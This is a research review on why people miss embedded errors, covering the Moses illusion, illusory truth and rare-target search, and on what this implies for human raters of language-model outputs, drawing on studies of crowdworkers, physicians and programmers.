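People tend to treat a text as more likely to be true when it is easy to take in, even if that ease has nothing to do with its truth. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency", and Speckmann reviews several experiments on its effect. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people judged statements true more often when they were shown in colours that were easy to read. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated sayings that rhyme, such as "woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions that don't, such as "woes unite enemies". The difference disappeared when they told people to separate a saying's poetic quality from its content.

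People seem to learn from experience to link ease of reading with truth, and they can unlearn it. In an experiment by Unkelbach (2007), people judged statements and received feedback on their answers. For some of them, the statements printed in high contrast were mostly false. Afterwards, these people were less inclined to believe high-contrast statements. Most of what people read is true, so in daily life it is reasonable to trust a claim that is easy to read. This becomes a problem when false claims are just as easy to read as true ones.

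Making text harder to read might make people more careful, if ease makes them trusting. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz tested this in 2008 by printing the Moses question in a font that was hard to read. Gao, Dera and colleagues (2019) report in *Is less readable liked better?* that people noticed the error more often in this font. Song and Schwarz's explanation was that the font made people put more effort into processing the sentence. The result is attractive because changing a font is easy, and it drew a lot of attention.

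Later studies have not consistently supported the idea. Gao and colleagues cite some with similar results and others with contrary ones. In their own three experiments, with 513 readers of Dutch poems, a difficult font did not help people appreciate difficult poems, as it might have if it made them think harder. People did like easy poems better in an easy font. Liking a poem is very different from finding an error, so this is only indirect evidence. But the general claim that harder reading leads to deeper thought looks weaker than it did in 2008.

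Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested a more natural kind of difficulty. In three studies, they added a second mistake, such as a typo or a missing word, to questions like the one about Moses. Readers who spot a typo might start to read more closely and find the wrong name as well, or the typo might take up attention they would otherwise give to the meaning.

Their results support the second guess. The extra mistake distracted people from the error in meaning, and Hsu and Kaiser found no clear evidence that noticing the extra mistake led to deeper reading. They suggest that people may process text shallowly by default, even after they have noticed something wrong with it. In the answer about the seasons, a reader might correct a misspelled "hemisphere" and then feel that they had checked the sentence.

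This doesn't strictly contradict Song and Schwarz. A difficult font slows reading of the whole sentence, while a typo draws attention to one place, away from the wrong name. A typo also gives a reader who senses that something is off a harmless explanation. Even so, these studies are a reason to expect less from rough-looking text as a general way to keep readers alert.

Lee, Kim and Schwarz (2015) reported that people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the room smelled fishy, apparently because English speakers link that smell with suspicion. An effect this surprising needs several large replications before anyone relies on it.

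### Mental load and foreign languages

Comparing a sentence with memory takes some attention, so people should miss more errors when they are busy with something else. Beucler and colleagues found that people detected errors less often under pressure, but they always combined a memory task with a deadline, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

Differences between people are separate evidence that mental capacity matters. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite Hannon and Daneman (2001), who found that people's susceptibility to the illusion depended on their short-term memory capacity and on how well they could access knowledge in long-term memory. A reader with little spare capacity may have to choose between following the question and checking it.

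People also seem to miss more errors when they read in a foreign language, although the evidence is thin. This is probably because they spend more effort working out what the words mean and have less attention left for asking whether the claim is right. The finding, if it holds, would count against the idea behind the difficult fonts. If difficulty alone made people careful, readers of a foreign language should catch more errors than native readers, because their reading is harder too. Difficulty may help only when it makes readers suspicious without using up the attention they need to check.

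### What a missed error leaves behind

Missing an error can change how a reader later answers a question about the same fact. Bottoms and colleagues gave people distorted questions, then general-knowledge questions, and found that people who had missed an error were more likely to use it as an answer. For example, someone who missed a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean might later name the Atlantic when asked which ocean is largest. Knowing the right fact beforehand did not protect people from this.

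Part of the link between missing an error and later giving a wrong answer may come from differences in how firmly people knew the facts, since researchers can't control who misses an error they are shown. A person who only weakly remembers the correct answer is probably more likely both to miss the error and to answer wrongly later. This is compatible with Cantor and Marsh's finding that students missed and repeated fewer errors in their own field.

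Reading a false claim can also make it seem truer the next time, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the original study, Hasher and colleagues (1977) had people rate the validity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new. Half of all the statements were false, such as the claim that Zachary Taylor was the first US president to die in office (it was William Henry Harrison). People rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones. The usual explanation is again fluency, since people find a statement easier to take in the second time and mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

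*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies in this field tend to report larger effects, probably in part because researchers are less likely to publish small studies that find nothing. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimate that repetition raises judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. This effect is small, but it appears with many kinds of material. It was about as large for false statements as for true ones, but smaller for news headlines, at 0.17, perhaps because people are already wary of headlines.

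### Does knowing better protect people?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct fact. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition works only on claims people are unsure about. In the first experiment, people read 88 statements and then judged the truth of 176, half of which they had just seen. Afterwards they answered multiple-choice questions that tested which facts they knew.

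Fazio and colleagues also asked whether people consult their knowledge before or after they respond to the feeling of ease. They compared two simple models. Suppose someone judges a false statement. Let F be the chance that the feeling of ease decides the answer, K the chance that the person retrieves the fact that contradicts the statement, and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither happens. If ease comes first, then

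P("true") = F + (1 - F)(1 - K)G

If knowledge comes first, then

P("true") = (1 - K)(F + (1 - F)G)

The models differ most when the person is certain to retrieve the fact (K = 1). The first formula then gives F, so repetition can still make the person accept the falsehood, while the second gives 0. Fazio and colleagues found that the model in which ease comes first fitted their data better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this conclusion. It points out that a false statement is less likely than a true one to remind people of the relevant fact, and that people who do retrieve the fact still have to notice the conflict. The original knowledge-first model assumed that people retrieve the fact equally often for true and false statements, so the revised model allows K to be lower for false ones. When the researchers applied revised versions of both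 models to seven existing datasets, neither was clearly better.

They then ran two new experiments. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, and later judged 120 statements as true or false. Repetition raised belief even in falsehoods so implausible that almost anyone would know they were wrong, but only by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. Only the knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well.

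In the second experiment, 126 students saw either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. For instance, the helpful hint before the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not significantly change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again did better than its rival, but this time it did not fit the data well.

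It is therefore doubtful that ease of processing generally overrides knowledge, although the 2015 results seemed to show this. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that knowledge gives only partial protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect of repetition for claims that go against people's convictions. Age may also matter, since Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017), in *Competing cues*, found that older adults relied on what they knew even when a false statement felt easy to process.

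Payment does little to reduce the effect of repetition, as with the Moses illusion. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021), 321 people in Cologne judged 120 statements, half of which they had seen earlier for 1.5 seconds each. Depending on their group, they gained or lost 10 cents, 5 cents or nothing per answer. Overall, people called 63 percent of the repeated statements true and 51 percent of the new ones. In the main analysis, payment did not significantly change this gap. The best-paid group did try harder, averaging 4.2 seconds per statement compared with 3.8 seconds in the unpaid group.

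It was hard for payment to improve accuracy in this experiment because the statements were obscure, such as the claim that the first windmills were built in Persia. People judged only about 52 percent of all statements correctly, barely better than chance. Extra effort can't help people recall facts they never learned, so the experiment is a better test of whether paying people stops them from trusting familiar claims than of whether it helps them use what they know. The Moses experiments test the use of knowledge better, because people knew most of the facts.

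### Warnings and instructions to judge accuracy

What people do when they first read a claim makes a bigger difference. In experiments on the illusory truth effect, people may just read the statements, rate how interesting each one is, or judge whether it is true. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the repetition effect was 0.47 standard deviations after plain reading and 0.42 after an unrelated task. When people had judged truth from the start, it was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* also reports that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy, whether they have seen a lot of advertising beforehand or only a little.

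In a 2020 study by Brashier and colleagues, which Speckmann reviews, judging a statement's truth at first reading kept falsehoods from seeming truer when repeated, but only for people who knew the relevant facts. Ye and colleagues note that the benefit seems to fade after about two days. Some people may just remember their first judgment and repeat it, although the benefit remains when researchers account for how well people remember the statements.

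General warnings helped much less. Some experiments have found that a warning weakens the effect of repetition, but across studies, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect between people who were warned that some statements were false and people who weren't. Information about particular claims worked better. When people learned that a specific statement was false, for instance through feedback after reading it, they later rated it as less true than a new statement. When a statement was simply labeled "false", repetition no longer reliably made it seem truer, but only a few studies tested such labels. A vaguer label, that fact-checkers dispute the claim, had little impact.

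These results don't necessarily conflict with the Moses illusion. People in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments knew that some questions were faulty and still accepted about half of the faulty ones, but their instructions were closer to a general warning than to a truth judgment. Their main task was to work out how many animals there were, and the false claim about Moses was only background. Someone asked whether "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" is true has to judge the claim itself. When Erickson and Mattson asked for such judgments, misses fell by about half, although they also moved the wrong name to the start of the sentence, which may explain part of the drop. Asking for a judgment on each claim may therefore help with both effects, but the evidence is much stronger for repetition than for embedded errors.

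The table below gives the direction of each effect and how much confidence the evidence supports.

| Factor | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | Slightly fewer illusion answers, mainly because people skip more questions; hardly any more errors found | High for small sums in short experiments |
| Errors being more common | Readers catch more of them, possibly with more false alarms | Moderate |
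| Expertise in the subject | Readers catch more errors but still miss some | Moderate |
| Font that is hard to read | More errors caught in one early study; mixed results for related claims since | Low |
| Typo or missing word nearby | Readers catch fewer errors in meaning | Low to moderate |
| Time pressure combined with mental load | Readers catch fewer errors | Moderate to high |
| Reading in a foreign language | Readers probably catch fewer errors | Low |
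| Having missed the error before | Readers more often give the error as an answer later | Moderate |
| Having read the false claim before | The claim seems slightly truer, often even to people who know better | High |
| Judging truth at first reading | Repetition has much less effect, at least for a day or two | Moderate to high |
| General warning that some claims are false | Little or no change in the effect of repetition | Moderate |

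## How far do these findings carry over to rating model outputs?

In a Moses experiment, someone reads one short question, and the false detail has no bearing on the answer, whereas a rater reads several paragraphs and judges how good they are. These differences could make errors easier or harder to notice. In several experiments people answer about half of the distorted questions, but that does not show that raters miss half of all embedded errors.

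### Reasons to expect fewer misses

Companies ask raters to evaluate answers, and people who are looking for faults should find more of them. Erickson and Mattson's true/false experiment offers some support for this. But a rater can choose the better of two answers without judging every claim. They can see that answer A is clearer and more complete than answer B without checking whether either is right about Christmas in Sydney. Rating therefore lies somewhere between answering a question and checking a list of facts, and how much checking raters do probably depends on their instructions.

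Some raters can also search the web or run code. The laboratory findings matter least when raters run code, because a failed test can expose an error that nobody suspected. But a rater with no doubts has no reason to start a web search. Checking every claim would work, but two answers with eight claims each would require sixteen searches for one preference label.

Another difference is that raters often see two answers side by side, and a contradiction between them can point to the error. This helps only if the second answer covers the same detail and gets it right. Suppose the second answer mentions Christmas in Sydney in 40 percent of comparisons and makes the same mistake in a quarter of those. The answers then contradict each other in only 30 percent of comparisons. Shared mistakes are quite likely, since both answers often come from the same model. The rater also has to notice the contradiction,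 and the conflicting statements may be several paragraphs apart.

The most serious objection is that many model errors concern facts the rater never knew. In an invented example, raters know the relevant fact for 40 of 100 errors and miss 20 of those, and they miss 54 of the other 60. Only 20 of the 74 misses are knowledge neglect. Raters could therefore miss most errors even if the Moses illusion explained only a minority of the misses. The illusion probably explains more of them when the topic is everyday knowledge or the rater is an expert.

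### Which errors do models make?

The illusion depends on the wrong word being close in meaning to the right one. Language models probably make this kind of mistake more often than they substitute an unrelated word, because they build sentences from likely continuations, and "Moses" is likelier than "Nixon" in a sentence about the Ark. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a model draws true and false continuations from the same probability distribution. If so, a false detail should read as smoothly as a true one.

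Their argument is theoretical, and they give no data on how often models make near-miss errors. They also claim that models don't evaluate truth at all, which is a much stronger claim than this point needs. The point holds as long as plausible words are more probable than implausible ones and training hasn't removed all the plausible mistakes.

### Proofreading and peer review

Proofreaders look for errors from the start, so being busy with another question can't explain the errors they miss. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 24 younger and 24 older adults passages of about 350 words to correct. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun", or "smokers" swapped with "nonsmokers". When the errors were unmarked, people found and corrected 76 percent of the spelling errors, 63 percent of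 the grammar errors and only 39 percent of the meaning errors. They had seven minutes per passage, which is ample time for 350 words.

The 39 percent figure understates how many errors people noticed, because they had to correct the errors as well as notice them. The passages contained an error about every 15 words, far more than a good model answer would. This should have kept readers suspicious, but the typos may have distracted them from the meaning, as Hsu and Kaiser found with Moses-type questions. Detection rates also depend heavily on the material. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, readers spotted between 21 and 43 percent of common Danish misspellings, depending on the type. So Shafto's comparison between types of error is more useful than the exact percentages for predicting what raters will do.

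Peer reviewers also judge long, fluent texts, and they have expert knowledge. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to assess three reports of medical trials, each with nine major errors added. On average, they found 2.6 of the nine. *Keep calm and carry on*, which discusses the same experiment, gives averages from 2.58 to about 3, depending on the report. Some reviewers may have stopped listing problems once they had enough to reject the paper, and others may not have known the relevant methods. The experiment didn't test the reviewers' knowledge, so it can't show how many of the missed errors they could have recognized.

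### Code review

A code review experiment came closer to checking what reviewers knew. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to a program. For 80 of them, the change contained SQL injection, a well-known security flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary input field. In the first review, 52 found it. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where it was, and 13 of the 28 who had missed it found it.

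These 13 people evidently knew enough to recognize the flaw, and they usually said they had missed it because they hadn't been thinking about security. A few participants said they had noticed it the first time but weren't sure it was a problem. The other 15 may not have known about SQL injection, or may have overlooked it twice.

The remaining 66 participants reviewed a program with a less familiar flaw, which was that it accepted a number without checking that it was in a sensible range. Only 14 found the flaw at first, and 7 of the other 52 found it after the warning. Even within one experiment, the share of missed flaws that participants found after a warning ranged from about an eighth to nearly half.

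Reviewers' beliefs about what they are looking for strongly affect what they find. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues told some of their 150 participants at the outset to focus on security, and report that this made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. A rater told to judge overall helpfulness is more like a reviewer who didn't get this instruction.

Raters may also lose attention before the end of a long output. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 participants review a code change spread over five files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. One bug, a discount rule that left out a group of customers, was found by 34 of 56 people when its file came first and 18 of 50 when it came last. Position made no significant difference for the other bug, a missing line that made the program run on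 into the wrong case. Thirty participants found neither bug. Most participants didn't think position had affected them, so asking raters whether they read the end of an answer carefully may not reveal much.

### When errors are rare

Most claims in a good answer are true, so a rater looking for errors is looking for something rare. Psychologists have studied such searches mainly with pictures. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed a target 7 percent of the time when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Even rarer targets can be harder to find. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92 percent of those that appeared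 more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

These percentages are close to what raters may face. If one answer in ten contains a single error and each answer makes eight claims, one claim in 80 is false, or about 1.3 percent. Any particular kind of error, such as a reversed season, is even rarer. But it isn't clear whether a reader's suspicion depends on the share of faulty answers or the share of faulty claims.

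Professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. They also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference between the two settings. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were clearly visible.

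The main cause seems to be a change in response bias. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report them, as signal detection theory predicts, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift in bias was 1.80 standard deviations, though the true shift is probably smaller because small studies tended to report larger effects.

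The effect also depends on how common people believe targets are. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they learned after each response whether they were right. Without that feedback, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result for both experts and novices in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous blood cells in which the shift was larger with feedback. Raters who never learn whether their ratings were right may therefore be less affected.

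But people can also learn that errors are rare without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells. The students got no feedback in the main part, but they knew what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10 percent, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. The majority vote of seven students had a slightly higher miss rate. Voting helps when each person is usually right, but if seven people each independently have a 60 percent chance of missing an error, the majority misses it 71 percent of the time.

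Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform that supplies labels for medical AI. A third of the images came with feedback. The rest were there to be labelled, and 20 percent of them always showed cancerous cells. When the share of feedback images showing cancerous cells rose from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. This is good evidence that experience with some items changes how labellers judge others.

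A radiologist looking for a tumour knows roughly what one looks like, but a rater has to recall a fact to tell a false sentence from a true one, because the two look the same. The effect of rarity on willingness to object seems likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on pictures, but its size may differ.

### Repetitive and hurried work

Raters often repeat the same task many times, so their attention can easily drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people who searched for rare or common targets, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that rarity leaves sensitivity unchanged, because people whose minds wander should be worse at telling targets from other things. Mind wandering could operate alongside other causes, but one study of this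 size can't show how much each contributes.

Hurried raters may also skim. *Eye Movements on Semantic and Orthographic Anomalies While Skimming and Reading* (Montás, Eskenazi and Schotter, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that people reading for comprehension were the most sensitive to anomalous words, followed by speed readers, then by people scanning for the topic. We would expect this pattern from shallow processing. However, the abstract is two sentences long and gives neither the number of readers nor the size of the differences. It also doesn't separate misspelled words from words with the wrong meaning, and eye movements don't show whether a reader would have reported the problem.

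### Six predictions about raters

Researchers could test whether the laboratory findings carry over by planting errors in real model answers. They would need to count false alarms as well as hits. They would also need to test raters' knowledge afterwards, because all but the last of these predictions concern errors that raters know enough to correct.

1. Raters will catch near-miss substitutions less often than unrelated ones, as with Moses and Nixon. One version of an answer about the discovery of penicillin could credit Louis Pasteur, and another could credit Mozart. If raters who know that it was Alexander Fleming caught both equally often, the best-established laboratory finding would not apply to rating.

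2. Raters will miss more errors in background clauses than in main claims, because the false name in a Moses question is also background. "Christmas in Sydney falls in winter" should be easier to catch than "Sydney, where Christmas falls in winter, has famous beaches". Equal detection rates for the two versions, at the same point in the same answer, would count against this.

3. Detection will fall as models improve and errors become rarer, at least if raters know or learn how rare they are. To test this, researchers could mix the same faulty answers with few sound answers for one group and many for another. An equal hit rate in both groups would refute the prediction. If hits fell but false alarms didn't, rarity would matter for some reason other than reluctance to object. Comparing an old model with a new one is a poor test, because their errors may differ in kind as well as in number.

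4. Paying for accurate ratings will help only a little, as in the experiments with trivia questions. A bonus that clearly raised hits without raising false alarms would refute this. Paying specifically for each error found might do more, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward weakened the effect of rarity in visual search. But raters might then simply object more often.

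5. Experts will catch more errors in their own field but still miss some that they could correct. Two results could refute this: experts might do no better in their own field than in others, or they might catch practically every error whose correction they know. Expertise may not help with rarity, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far it shifted their responses.

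6. A search engine will help raters more with facts they don't know than with facts they know but fail to apply, because people usually search when they have a question. Researchers could give only half of the raters access to search and use the knowledge check to sort the errors. If search raised detection just as much for facts that raters already knew, the prediction would be wrong, and raters would probably be checking claims that they had no particular reason to doubt.

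## Do raters of model outputs miss errors in practice?

People who judge model outputs miss many errors, even in their own field. In experiments, programmers, physicians and other experts missed about two fifths to two thirds of the errors. The tasks differed too much for these figures to give a general miss rate for raters. It is also less clear than in the laboratory why people miss errors, because researchers have rarely tested whether those who missed an error knew enough to catch it.

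### What crowdworkers report

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied a task close to ordinary rating for RLHF. Crowdworkers recruited online rated news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions written by several models. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful for what it shows about the raters.

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score each output from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought was important. Another group marked whether the output had any of ten faults: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the prompt, and self-contradiction. The researchers then used a lasso regression, which predicts a number from several factors and drops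 those that add little, to see which faults went with lower scores. Six did. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the prompt had much smaller effects. The other four faults each appeared in less than 1 percent of outputs, so the study provides little evidence about how much they matter.

The small effect of factual errors on scores doesn't show that raters overlooked them. Raters may have noticed an error and cared more about something else. The regression also relied on other crowdworkers to mark the errors, and unreliable marks make any real effect look smaller. Those crowdworkers agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

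In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks of a sample of 300 outputs. They also varied the tone by giving the model a hidden instruction to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or in an authoritative and persuasive one. The cautious instruction made models refuse far more often, so the results below exclude refusals.

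| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, careful check | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, careful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Assertive outputs had the most factual errors, and crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in outputs generated without any instruction on tone, and less than a tenth as often in assertive outputs. Complicated language had no such effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1 percent of simply worded outputs and 4.4 percent of complex ones.

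These ratios aren't detection rates, because the crowdworkers may have marked some outputs that were fine. The researchers also knew what they were testing and may have applied a stricter standard. Combining several people's marks probably hid some detections. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the majority view of four people and counted a tie as half an error, and the second experiment had a similar setup. If each person independently had a 30 percent chance of catching an error, this method would record about 22 percent of them.

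Lack of time might explain why the crowdworkers missed the factual errors. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both outputs and look for at least seven kinds of fault. Lack of access to sources doesn't explain the missed errors, since the instructions asked the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

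The inconsistencies are more revealing, because catching them requires no outside knowledge. An output is inconsistent with the prompt if, for example, a summary changes a detail of the news article. The crowdworkers had the article in front of them, so ignorance can't easily explain why, without any instruction on tone, they marked inconsistencies only a third as often as the researchers did. This resembles Reder and Kusbit's finding that people accepted distorted questions shortly after studying the correct facts, although the crowdworkers may not have had time to compare the summary with the article.

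Tone appears to change response bias, with people more willing to report an error when an answer sounds cautious. Without false alarm rates, it isn't clear whether sensitivity changed as well.

### Overall impressions

A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect judgments about its details. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an output with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced output lower more than 97 percent of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also marked misplaced outputs as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A rater can therefore mark down a faulty answer without finding what is wrong with it.

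Overall scores also followed the marked errors more closely when the person scoring had just checked the output for faults.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, saw a similar blurring of judgments with newer chatbots. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds. The first round had ten questions about real events, the second had seven about everyday problems, and the third had six designed to mislead the chatbots, for instance by asking about an event that never took place. The evaluators and the two analysts who reviewed their judgments were all researchers on the team. Much of the analysis is qualitative, and the study gives no detection rate.

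The evaluators often confused one criterion with another. When they judged correctness, for example, they sometimes commented on how detailed or up to date the answer was. They also tended to reward long answers and answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. In the first round, one evaluator complained that an answer was too brief to be fully justified, although the analysts thought it was clear and complete.

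One case resembles the mistake about Christmas in Sydney. The prompt was a request for help planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossoms, with travel possible only in mid-May. Le Chat recommended three cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms have usually finished by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this, although this answer contained the fact they needed.

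Evaluators in the third round had specific instructions to report errors, but they still missed some. When asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that the charter didn't exist, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this, even though they knew the purpose of the experiment.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. This is plausible because evaluators and analysts both described the mental load as overwhelming. But the questions and rating forms changed between rounds, which took place in different months, so the trend could have other causes. The study had three evaluators and didn't test what they knew, so it is better evidence of how misses happen than of how common they are or what causes them.

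### Physicians and other experts

Experts should be less likely to miss an error through ignorance. Biro et al. (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, the average physician missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four.

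Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and only five physicians flagged it. Another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Primary care physicians almost certainly know about both conditions, so knowledge neglect plausibly explains why physicians missed these errors. It less clearly explains the third error, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, because some physicians may not have known the latest guidance. The fourth was a typo in the name of a medication.

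The two missed diagnoses also differ from the Moses illusion. A reader of the Moses question sees the wrong name and can compare it with the right one, whereas these physicians had to think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention. Reading a benign explanation in the draft first may have made this harder.

At least 65 percent of the physicians missed each error, but only 35 to 45 percent, depending on the error, sent the faulty draft without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft and left the error in. Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

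*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, also counted false alarms. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors planted in the AI's ratings and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a response bias of about 0.7. The experts were therefore worse than Ana in the earlier example at telling correct from incorrect, and more reluctant to object.

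Bigger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29 percent of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 percent when it was off by three and 55 percent when it was off by four. However, a rating is more a matter of judgment than a fact like the date of Christmas, so some experts may have noticed a two-point difference and considered it reasonable.

### Programmers who could run the code

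Programmers have an advantage over most raters because they can often test an answer. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions. The researchers found incorrect information in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which was far less reliable than current models.

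The programmers could search the web, read documentation and run code, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They still missed 39 percent of the incorrect answers. An answer counted as incorrect if anything in it was wrong, so these misses include embedded errors in otherwise useful answers. All 12 programmers tested code from at least one answer. According to Kabir and colleagues, they often missed errors that were hard to verify, such as those that required reading long documentation to check.

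The programmers were also short of time. They got through about five questions on average in 20 minutes, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. In interviews afterwards, seven said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. But Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how familiar people were with a topic and whether they missed errors in it. The programmers rated their own familiarity and could skip topics they didn't know, and there were only 56 pairs of ratings, so a real link could easily have gone undetected.

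The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time, and 77 percent of those answers were incorrect. Even choosing among ChatGPT's answers at random would have produced an incorrect one about 63 percent of the time, because it had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. A programmer may also have noticed an error and still found the answer more useful than the human one.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

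The programmers' comments suggest that a good explanation makes an answer more convincing, whether or not the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people, who each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and others saw trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated.

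People were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the correct answer as more likely to be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have favored the correct answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time, so they contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the models' explanations did not convey.

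In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. For the questions GPT-3.5 answered, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether it was right. They rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 54 percent of the time with long explanations, and 57 percent of the time with only a statement of how sure the model was.

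Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign that people processed the explanations shallowly. But it isn't evidence of knowledge neglect, because most of the participants didn't know the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right only 33 percent of the time, less often than the model was on the same questions. On the trivia questions, the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so those who didn't know an answer had little to go on except how the explanation sounded.

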